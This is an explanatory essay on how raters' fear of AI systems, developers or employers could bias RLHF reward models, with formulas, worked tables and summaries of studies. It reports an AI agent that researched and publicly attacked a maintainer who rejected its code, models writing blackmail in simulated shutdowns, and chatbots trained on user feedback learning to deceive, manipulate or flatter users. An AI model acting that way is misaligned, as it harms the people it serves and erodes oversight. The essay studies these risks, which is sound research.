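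The rule also makes it harder for users to judge what the developer wants. Anthropic began research in 2025 into whether its models might have interests that deserve moral consideration, and remains uncertain. A user who learns that the company protects its model from cruelty might conclude that the company also wants kind ratings, although the rule's exemption for pushback implies the opposite.

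### The agent that attacked a reviewer

One case gives people who judge AI outputs a more concrete reason for fear. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The change was a minor speed improvement (Willison, 2026). The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent had researched his background before publishing the attack.

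The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account on The Shamblog, includes the operator's statement that they did not order the attack or read it before publication. They had given the agent general instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to write a blog about its work. A file describing the agent's personality called it a programming god and included an instruction not to back down when it was right, but no instruction to harm anyone. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

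Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. His evidence for autonomy includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But nobody has verified the operator's account, and the operator had an incentive to play down their part.

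Shambaugh's position resembled a rater's, because rejecting the agent's code meant judging an AI system's output. The agent had been trying to get the code accepted, could see his decision, and could harm him by publishing under its own account. A maintainer who knows about the incident could reasonably expect that a similar agent might do the same. This expectation depends little on whether the agent or its operator was responsible, because the attack reaches the reviewer either way.

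Most raters are in a safer position than Shambaugh was. An annotator's choice normally stays on the platform, and the model has neither their name nor a way to publish anything about them. The rater closest to Shambaugh's position is a user who gives feedback to an agent that has access to their email, files and the internet. Such agents will probably make fear of the system more plausible for some raters, but a single case can't show that fear has changed anyone's ratings. Shambaugh still wrote several public posts about the attack and asked the operator to shut the agent down.

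### Reliance and attachment

People report depending on AI more often than fearing it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a May 2026 Elon University survey of US adults who use large language models. In the survey, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

This kind of dependence doesn't necessarily distort ratings. A driver who can't find their way without a navigation app has no reason to flatter it, because it gives everyone directions regardless of their opinion of it. People feel pressure to flatter a system when they believe that access or good treatment depends on what they say. The survey question on dependence was about habits of thought, so the 39% figure doesn't estimate how many users feel this pressure. Heavy reliance could make ratings more honest,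 since people who need good answers benefit when the developer learns about bad ones.

People attached to a companion chatbot may want to please it for its own sake, but they are a small minority. The Next Web reports that 10% of Americans use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, citing the Pew Research Center survey *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). More people may speak of chatbots in friendly terms. *People increasingly view chatbots as if they were friends* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports on Stanford University research in which Americans increasingly described chatbots as they would a friend, while trust in the chatbots' competence fell.

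That combination could produce misreporting. Someone who likes a chatbot but thinks its answers are poor may rate them kindly, as people do with a friend's cooking. They may believe that criticism would hurt the chatbot. Blair and colleagues include harm to other people, as well as to the respondent, among the reasons for misreporting, and a user who regards the companion as a person could feel that pressure whether or not it has feelings.

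Users may also worry about what the developer will do, even when the chatbot itself poses no threat. A user might give a companion high ratings for fear that low ones will lead the company to change the companion's personality or withdraw it. But a user who wants the companion to improve has a reason to give low ratings. Any bias could therefore go in either direction, and which one cannot be determined from usage figures alone.

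Attachment also makes a user's private preference harder to identify. If a user enjoys a clumsy reply because it came from a companion they love, a high rating is honest.

### Workers under AI management

People have a more ordinary reason to fear a system when it has some control over their work. Suppose software assigns shifts in a warehouse and the employer asks workers to rate it. A worker who needs more hours may suspect that the ratings go into the same database as the rest of their record, that the managers who bought the software want good results, and that a complaint will lead to worse shifts. All four conditions then hold, even if the software never uses the ratings.

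In this example, the worker can hardly separate the system from the employer. The software makes the assignment, but the employer chose the software and can overrule it. Hiding the ratings from the software would help only if workers also believed that managers couldn't see them.

The threat of replacement could push ratings down instead. Professionals who grade AI answers in their own field may expect high scores to encourage employers to automate their work. The Next Web reports that 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of the US public, thought AI would change the way people work for the better within two decades. The question did not cover ratings, but the result suggests that many potential raters see AI as a threat to their work. If some of them mark good answers as bad to protect their jobs, that is also preference falsification. Fear at work may make ratings too high or too low, depending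 on whether raters worry more about offending their employer or losing their occupation.

### Staff who fear their own models

People at AI companies know more than other raters about what the systems can do. Some of them have warned publicly that the technology could be dangerous, and some have resigned over safety concerns.

These employees fear what the models might do to the world, which is different from expecting a model to punish them for a low rating. An employee who believes that a model is dangerous can still feel free to criticise it, and may even be more willing to because they think its faults are serious.

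Any pressure to misreport is more likely to come from the employer than from the AI system. Employees may rate a model through internal tools that record their names, and may expect bad results to delay a release that colleagues have worked on for months. But a company that wants to find dangerous behaviour has reason to reward people who report it. Whether employees expect to be punished or rewarded for reporting a problem probably depends on how managers treated the last person who did.

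An employee who wants to delay a release might also have a motive to rate the model more harshly than they think it deserves. Fear of the model's effects on the world would then lower its scores, while fear of managers who want to release it would raise them.

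## What does a reward model learn from frightened raters?

Training fits the reward model to the choices raters record, regardless of whom they fear. If fear changes those choices, the reward model learns to predict the changed choices.

### Private quality plus fear

Suppose a rater privately values output A at r(A). Fear adds a further amount, t(A), which is larger the more the rater thinks the system would want A to win. The rater then chooses as if A were worth the sum:

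s(A) = r(A) + t(A)

For example, a user asks an assistant about its own faults. Output A plays them down, and output B lists them frankly. For a rater who believes that the system wants to look good, the fear term t is higher for A than for B. If the outputs were two recipes for lentil soup, the rater would probably see no reason for the system to favour either, so t would be the same for both. The formula also covers fear of a developer or employer, in which case t depends on what the developer or employer seems to want.

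Putting these sums into the Bradley–Terry formula gives:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−([r(A) − r(B)] + [t(A) − t(B)])))

The choices depend only on the sum of the two bracketed terms, so a Bradley–Terry fit recovers s and not r. *ResponseRank* (2025) summarises the standard result for a fixed set of outputs: if enough comparisons connect the outputs, the fitted scores approach the underlying ones, up to a constant, as data accumulate. With frightened raters, the underlying scores are r + t, so more data bring the reward model closer to them.

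If fear shifts a rater's scores for both outputs equally, it cancels out when they compare the two. Someone who is nervous about criticising anything the system writes might give every answer an extra star, but their comparisons would not change. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found something similar for badly calibrated raters, where a systematic shift in the labels barely affected its reward models.

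Raters' fear affects what a reward model learns when it differs between the two outputs being compared. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a parallel result for raters who favour agreement. They sort the answers to a prompt into those that endorse a user's false belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can give one group a higher average reward than the other. Similarly, fear of offending the system may be detectable when raters compare a flattering answer with a critical one, but not when they compare two equally flattering answers.

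Whether a reward model learns to favor flattery depends on both how often and how strongly raters prefer the flattering answer. Shapira and colleagues show that a few pairs on which raters overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many on which they narrowly prefer agreement. Similarly, a few flattering answers so bad that even frightened raters reject them could offset a mild preference for flattery elsewhere.

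Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. This is consistent with reward models learning a bias that raters share, although a model may also fail to recognise a correct answer. The experiment concerned sycophancy and did not measure raters' fear.

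### Why more raters do not help

If candid raters choose B over A 80% of the time, the share recorded from 100 raters has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 10,000 raters, the standard error falls to 0.4 points.

Now suppose that a quarter of raters always choose A out of fear. The expected share for B is 60%, however many people take part. With 10,000 raters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 61%, so the developer has a very precise but wrong estimate of the share who prefer B.

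Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a general formula for the effect of psychological strain on raters' choices. If a share f of labels comes from affected raters, and strain changes their probability of choosing an output by δ, the overall rate changes by f × δ. In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20% of labels and changes that probability by 15 percentage points, so an even split between two outputs becomes 53% to 47%, and the learned reward gap becomes about 0.12. That is small for one pair, but the same bias could recur across a class of prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have not measured it in raters.

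Their calculation also covers raters who work together and respond alike. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide only about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average lean, but it makes any estimate of it less certain. A rumour that one contractor punishes harsh ratings could produce such a correlation.

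Fears that differ between raters may partly cancel. If half the raters think the developer wants praise and the other half think it wants criticism, the average bias could be close to zero. The individual fears would still make choices less consistent, which pushes the share of raters recorded as preferring each response towards 50% and shrinks the differences between the rewards the model learns to assign.

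### How many frightened raters does it take?

In the earlier example of outputs about the assistant's faults, suppose that candid raters choose the frank one, B, 80% of the time, and that a share f of raters are so afraid that they always choose A, regardless of quality. The overall rate for B is then 0.8(1 − f), and the reward model's estimate of the gap r(B) − r(A) is the logarithm of the odds of choosing B.

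The table compares this with random error, in which the same share of all labels flips to the opposite choice.

| Share affected | B's share with fear | Learned gap with fear | B's share with random flips | Learned gap with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 72% | 0.94 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.41 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 50% | 0 |
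| 60% | 32% | −0.75 | 44% | −0.24 |

With fear, the gap reaches zero at f = 0.375. Beyond that, the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that most candid raters think is worse. Frightened raters change labels only from B to A, so they can reverse the order with fewer than half of the labels affected. Random flips also change some labels from A to B, so they reverse the order only when they affect more than half of the labels.

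The reversal point also depends on how strongly candid raters prefer B, so fear reverses close calls first. If candid raters choose B with probability p, the order reverses when f exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). That threshold is 47% of raters at p = 0.95, 17% at p = 0.6 and 9% at p = 0.55. Under random flipping, it is 50% in every case.

In the additive model, fear gives A an advantage of 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98 when the share of frightened raters is f = 0.25. The same share would give A an advantage of 2.04 on a pair where candid raters choose B 95% of the time. Because the fear term varies from pair to pair when candid and frightened raters are mixed, a single set of Bradley–Terry scores may only approximate their choices.

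These values of f are illustrative because researchers have not established how many raters misreport out of fear. A rater who misreports out of fear half the time and is otherwise candid counts as half a frightened rater.

### Fear as hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples in the paper include a rater's identity and the instructions the rater followed. A rater's fear also fits the definition.

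Bradley–Terry training on preference data from frightened raters provably ranks outputs by their Borda count. An output's Borda count, a term also used for a voting rule, is its average probability of winning against the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each output any score.

The Borda count can put A above B even while most raters choose B over A. Add a vague answer, C, to the example. Candid raters choose B over C 80% of the time and are evenly split between A and C. Frightened raters always rank A first, C second and B last. If 35% of raters are frightened, the results are:

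| Output | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plays down faults | – | 48% | 67.5% | 57.8% |
| B, frank | 52% | – | 52% | 52% |
| C, vague | 32.5% | 48% | – | 40.3% |

B beats both alternatives, but A has the higher average because it does so well against C. The reward model therefore ranks A first. In this example, B loses first place once about 31% of raters are frightened, compared with 37.5% when A and B are the only outputs.

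Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned ranking of outputs matches their ranking by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every output's value, and that distribution is reasonably well behaved. Carelessness might roughly meet these conditions, but fear does not, because its effect depends on the output's content.

Even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which output has the higher average utility, partly because they don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Their mild preference wins, even though the poorer minority needs the information badly. Likewise, one rater's serious objection to an answer may count for no more than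 another rater's mild liking.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each output a range of possible scores. They used Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With one version of the method, the output explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness data, and only 53% when it was trained on both. The drop is a sign that something unrecorded was influencing the raters' choices.

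A mixture of candid and frightened raters might produce a similar drop, but differences in taste could too, so the method would not identify fear as the cause. If all raters were equally afraid, there might be no extra variation.

### Why ratings cannot separate fear from taste

Suppose 60% of labels favour B. It could be that all raters are candid and 60% prefer B, that a quarter are frightened into choosing A and 80% of the others prefer B, or that 40% are frightened into choosing A and everyone else prefers B. All three populations produce the same data, so collecting more labels would not distinguish them. If some raters might instead feel pressure to choose B, most candid raters could prefer A.

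The additive model has the same ambiguity. Let w(A) measure how much output A would please the system, and let the fear term t be k × w(A). Moving part of t into r leaves every sum r + t, and so every predicted choice, unchanged. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) proves a similar result for ratings that depend on a note's quality and political viewpoint. For any two notes with different viewpoints, their order of quality can be reversed without changing any rating.

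*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can be defined to produce the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. When the behaviour is rating an AI system, fear is part of the planner. A rater who always praises a system may love it, or may hate it and have a planner that produces praise out of fear.

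More observation can't resolve this, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly. They show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as a scientist normally would, also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. One short explanation is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Another is that the person's only wish is to do exactly what they did.

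Simplicity also fails to distinguish an explanation of someone's behavior from its opposite. A person who wants something and pursues it behaves just like one who wants the opposite and works against their own wishes. Describing the second person takes only a few extra instructions, which reverse both what the person wants and whether they act for or against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible account of a human will be more complicated than the absurd ones. This argument has a weakness that the mirror-image argument does not. It relies on how intricate human biases are and on the failure of past attempts to describe them, but an intricate account could still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour.

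Preferring simpler explanations of ratings might do harm when raters are frightened. "The rater liked A" is simpler than "the rater liked B but was afraid to choose it", so a developer who always preferred the simpler explanation would mistake ratings given out of fear for the raters' real preferences.

The theorem leaves open the possibility of knowing people's preferences, since real raters are not arbitrary planners, but that knowledge has to come partly from elsewhere, such as assumptions about how people behave. Narrower models lead to the same conclusion. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that choice rates alone can't separate what people value from how closely they read and what they choose by default. Using a larger reward model, adding a prior belief about the rewards or collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity.

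Random assignment of outputs does not remove the effect of fear on ratings. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out when choice rates reveal how outputs affect labels. The main requirement is that nothing unrecorded influences both which outputs people see and how they rate them. This requirement is often not met when users write their own prompts. For example, people who are wary of a chatbot may ask it different questions and also rate it differently.

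Assigning prompts at random would solve that problem, but the comparison would still measure the effect of outputs on the choices raters report. If frank criticism of the system makes raters nervous, their nervousness is part of that effect.

### What outside information would help

To separate raters' fear from their tastes, a developer needs evidence about at least one of them from outside the ordinary ratings. The most direct source would be a small group of raters whom the developer has good reason to consider candid, perhaps because they have no contract to lose. If 80% of this group choose response B and only 60% of ordinary raters do, the difference suggests that fear lowered B's share by 20 percentage points, provided the two groups have similar tastes.

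The developer would also have to use the trusted labels to estimate the distortion, because adding 100 of them to 900 ordinary ones would raise B's share only from 60% to 62%. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that mixing a few human labels into many biased labels from AI judges does not generally correct the bias and may reinforce it.

The developer can also estimate the effect of fear using pairs of answers for which it already knows what people would prefer. One pair might contain a flattering answer with an obvious factual error and a correct but critical answer. If raters choose the flattering answer but catch equally obvious errors on neutral subjects, the developer can rule out carelessness, and their choice would be some evidence of the pressure on them. The developer could then apply the correction to other pairs if fear affects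 those ratings in the same way.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this idea on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, who moved around a small grid. The researchers first learned how each simulated person planned from tasks with known rewards, then used this to infer the rewards in other tasks. Learning a bias sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network modeled the planning imprecisely, which lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained.

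Shah and colleagues also tried assuming that people act close to optimally. The equivalent for ratings would be to assume that most raters are nearly candid. This would rule out the stranger explanations, but it would also assume away much of the problem when fear is common.

Even a rough upper limit on how many raters fear affects would be useful. Suppose the developer knows that fear pushes raters only towards A and affects at most 10% of them. If 60% of labels favour B, the share that would favour B without fear must lie between 60% and about 67%. Finding such a limit would require a separate study of what raters believe.

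Asking frightened raters a different kind of question helps only if they answer it more candidly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses judgements of whether an answer exceeds two fixed quality thresholds to settle an ambiguity that comparisons leave open. But a rater who is afraid to rank a flattering answer second may also be afraid to say that it falls below a threshold.

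Developers could also change raters' fear by varying what raters believe the system can learn about them or by giving them a credible way to hide their answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise recommend targeted interventions, because passively collected preferences fit too many explanations.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) directly tested how wrong labels affect reward models, although fear did not cause the errors. Wu took 160,800 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness and randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. Wu then trained two kinds of network on the resulting data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), several times each, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

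The main measure was the reward margin, which is how far, on average, a model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. It halved at an estimated 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. In the example with an 80% candid preference, the learned gap halves at 22% with random flips and at 17% with fear.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranked in the same order as the raters, was much less sensitive to corruption. It fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. A model can keep most pairs in the right order while the score differences within those pairs shrink.

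Wu also swapped labels selectively, in one version on the 30% of pairs with the largest difference in score and in another on the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the pairs with the largest differences left most of the signal intact, while swapping those with the smallest nearly destroyed it in both networks. With DeBERTa, swapping the pairs with the smallest differences reversed the model's original preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the pairs with the largest differences and 44% for random swaps of half the labels.

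Wu tested whether weaker reward models would choose worse answers by using best-of-N selection, in which a system writes several answers and returns the highest-scoring one. A separate model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu used a reward model trained on the original labels to judge the selections. At 50% corruption, the answers that the corrupted reward model scored highest were no better than answers chosen at random, even though its own scores for the selected answers rose as it had more to choose from.

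The result at 50% is expected, because a label is then as likely to be swapped as correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes labels with this much random error as pure noise, and puts the error rate for most real annotation at 5–20%. Some training methods can correct for random errors if the developer knows their rate.

Wu's random swaps probably did less harm than the same number of labels changed by fear would do on subjects where raters are afraid. The share of confident correct predictions fell from 39% to almost zero, but confident wrong ones did not increase, so the swaps made the models less confident without teaching them the opposite preference. Fear, by contrast, changes labels in a consistent direction. If raters repeatedly favour answers that flatter the system, a reward model can learn to recognise flattery and score it highly, even in outputs that nobody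 has rated.

Fear may also affect ratings most in close calls, since a rater gives up less by misreporting a weak preference. Another of Wu's experiments suggests that many preferences are weak. Fifty online raters chose between pairs of responses, and were sometimes shown the response they had rejected as if it were their choice. They did not report 91% of these switches. Some may have noticed without objecting, since 40% of participants showed at least some awareness of the switches.

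On most other subjects, the swaps probably overstate the harm, because Wu's procedure corrupted every kind of pair, and frightened raters have little reason to misreport which of two soup recipes they prefer. Fear might therefore change only a few percent of all labels, far fewer than it took to halve the margin in Wu's models, and still reverse the reward model's preferences about criticism of the system.

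## Could training reward a system for frightening its raters?

The calculations so far treat fear as something raters bring with them to the task. But an AI system's outputs can also change how afraid people are, and training selects among those outputs by how well people rate them. This could produce a feedback loop:

1. Some outputs make raters more afraid of the system, or more dependent on it.
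2. Raters give those outputs higher ratings than they otherwise would.
3. The reward model learns to score such outputs highly.
4. Training makes them more common.

The system would not need to intend any of this, because training strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why. No experiment has shown the whole loop with frightened raters, but researchers have shown parts of it for other kinds of influence, such as flattery and deception.

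### Outputs that put pressure on people

The loop can start only if the model sometimes produces outputs that frighten people or make them dependent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which models such as Claude Opus faced a simulated shutdown and wrote blackmail messages to their human supervisors. Language models can therefore write threats, but we cannot estimate from such an artificial scenario how often they would do so in an ordinary chat.

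Milder pressure is common in some products. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) analysed 1,200 real farewells on the most-downloaded companion apps. The apps responded to 37% of them with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that the user would miss something.

There is also evidence that some users depend on chatbots. *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found users who asked Claude what to do before almost every action and worried about reaching their message limit. The conversations can't show whether Claude's replies caused the dependence or dependent people sought Claude out.

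An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people different outputs and then asking how safe they feel criticising the system. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) is a suitable starting point because its experiments in the US, the UK and India separately measure how manipulative a model's behaviour is and how it affects people's beliefs and decisions.

### Which output gets the credit?

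When raters compare two outputs, training would reward a threat only if the rater favoured the threatening output itself, perhaps because rejecting it seems risky. A threat that affected the ratings of both outputs equally would not change the comparison. Training could also reward frightening the user if the rating covered a whole conversation, because a high rating at the end would reinforce an early frightening message along with the rest.

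Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical account of this kind of influence. They let a person's reward function depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and so change how the person judges what it does next. If the person rates each step in their current state of mind, a system trained for the highest total maximises:

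R(step 1, judged with θ₁) + R(step 2, judged with θ₂) + …

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. The total over three steps is +100, so the best policy under this objective is to convert Bob, even though he would have objected at the start.

A threat could increase a system's total reward in the same way. If it lowers the next rating by two points and raises every rating after that by half a point, the total gain exceeds the loss from the fifth later rating onwards. A system trained on single, unconnected ratings would only be penalized for the threat.

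Shorter training horizons do not fully solve the problem, because some kinds of influence work immediately. Carroll and colleagues also compare standard RLHF to an objective that judges everything by the person's final state of mind. A user who rates a conversation at its end may already be afraid, and if so, the rating leaves out how they would have judged the threat beforehand.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Much of the difficulty is deciding which version of a person to satisfy. Fear is simpler in this respect than dependence, because a frightened rater still holds their original opinion and only reports a different one, while a dependent user may sincerely want more of what made them dependent.

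Data on real ratings are mixed. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average when users risked forming false beliefs or handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their values, and many of these users expressed regret. People seem to tolerate influence until they feel the harm. Fear is unpleasant from the start, so it would probably lower ratings unless users also believed that an honest rating was risky.

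### How optimisation spreads a trait

Shapira and colleagues show how a difference in reward becomes a difference in behaviour. The standard RLHF objective penalises drift from the starting model. Under this objective, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each output by exp(βr), where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

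If a share p of outputs has some trait, and all of them score Δ higher than the rest, the share after training is:

p × exp(βΔ) / (p × exp(βΔ) + 1 − p)

For βΔ = 3, the multiplier is about 20. A trait found in 10% of outputs rises to 69%, while one found in 0.01% rises only to 0.2%. Flattery is common in chatbots and threats are rare, so training would probably amplify flattery first even if both earned the same reward. The rare trait could still become common over repeated rounds. If each round starts from the previous round's model and the advantage stays the same, 0.01% becomes about 45% after three rounds.

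The same mechanism suppresses traits that score badly. Shapira and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreeing with the user's mistake, and reduced it where the reward model favoured correcting the mistake.

A reward model may also fail to learn a tendency in users' ratings. In another test, *Who's in Charge?* used 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over users' judgement. A reward model the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the best of up to 32 replies. This barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering, so the reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies much.

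### Traits that spread alongside good answers

Raters can reinforce a trait they do not care about. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model that used the word "AI" in its good answers to prompts containing "can you", but not in its poor ones. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the best and worst answer to each prompt. Because the labels recorded which answer won but not why, the reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to almost 100%.

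Human raters produced the same pattern in the labels, choosing an answer with the word over one without it in 36% of pairs and the reverse in 1.3%. In further tests, selecting the highest-scoring of several answers amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexism and attempts at self-preservation. A small advantage in quality raised the share of answers with the word from 11% to 33%, but the share did not rise without an advantage.

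The skewed labels also affected models that had no such link between the word and quality. Training with a reward model fitted to those labels raised the word's frequency from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in another. In a separate test with mixed data, the bias grew even when only 5% of the preference pairs favoured it.

In the same way, a model whose most helpful answers happened to encourage dependence could become more habit-forming, even if no rater felt dependent or afraid. We don't know whether this happens in practice. Hahm and colleagues created the link deliberately and leave open whether ordinary training produces one.

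### Learning to manipulate simulated users

The closest experiment to the full loop dates from 2024. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. They trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. There were four settings:

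| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking had failed | To lie about it, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

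Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The advice setting most resembles the fear loop, because the chatbot's reply changed what the user did and felt, which improved the rating. But the researchers programmed the harmful actions to go well for the users, a set-up they call unrealistic.

In a second experiment, only some of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly with everyone else. The result did not depend on telling the chatbot that these users were gullible.

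If nearly all candid raters reject a threatening answer, they would normally outvote a frightened minority. But a system that can tell users apart could learn to frighten only those who respond with better ratings. If it learned through a reward model, that model would need the same clues about the user as input.

Two remedies had limited success. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set, made little difference. Removing harmful conversations with GPT-4o-mini worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect the change in the trained models.

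The experiments are clearly limited as evidence about fear, because no real people took part, none of the simulated users was afraid, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters. Longer conversations would give a threat the most time to work, but when Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

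The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a related case from a deployed product. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also found that chat memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off. The model won approval by pleasing people, which is consistent with training producing flattery more readily than intimidation.

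### A disputed result with paid evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real people. They hired 35 evaluators to judge answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. RLHF raised their approval but barely improved correctness:

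| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs | 14 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The evaluators earned more for correct judgements, so they had a reason to be candid, and their mistakes were probably sincere. The study is therefore evidence about persuasion rather than fear.

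*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the size of the effect. They found that the reward models had never seen the stories. The model in training saw such short extracts that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing. When they supplied full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared.

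Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The pattern also disappeared when they kept the short extracts but used the newer model, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation. They accept that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead, as Carroll had argued in earlier work with Williams. They question how strongly this happens when paid annotators supply the ratings.

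### Where the loop would probably fail

A model usually has no way to harm its paid annotators. Williams and colleagues add that a model with no information about its annotators can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This protection is weaker when annotators hold their own conversations with the model, because their messages reveal something about them. Users have little of this protection when they rate a long-running assistant that stores past chats, has access to their email and is trained on their ratings.

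Open threats are also easy to spot, so most annotators would mark them down, safety filters would catch many, and training would then make them rarer. This argument is much weaker for hints, such as an assistant responding to a complaint by mentioning how much it knows about the user or how hard it would be to start again with another product. In the simulated-user experiments, AI judges reliably recognised blatant encouragement of harm but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

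Frightened users may leave, and the developer would then lose customers. Whether their leaving would also discourage the behaviour depends on what training measures. Suppose 60 of 100 users would normally give a thumbs-up and 40 a thumbs-down. A veiled threat drives away 50 of them before they rate, and 40 of the 50 who stay give a thumbs-up. The approval rate rises from 60% to 80%, although the number of thumbs-up falls from 60 to 40. Training on the approval rate would reward the threat, while training on the number of thumbs-up or on long-term use would penalise it.

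Some users can't easily leave. A worker whose employer has chosen the software must keep using it, and someone attached to a companion may find leaving painful. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found that manipulative farewells could keep people on an app after they had tried to go. It measured time spent, not ratings, but a developer that trained on time spent would directly reward those messages.

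## Would the usual checks on rating data reveal the problem?

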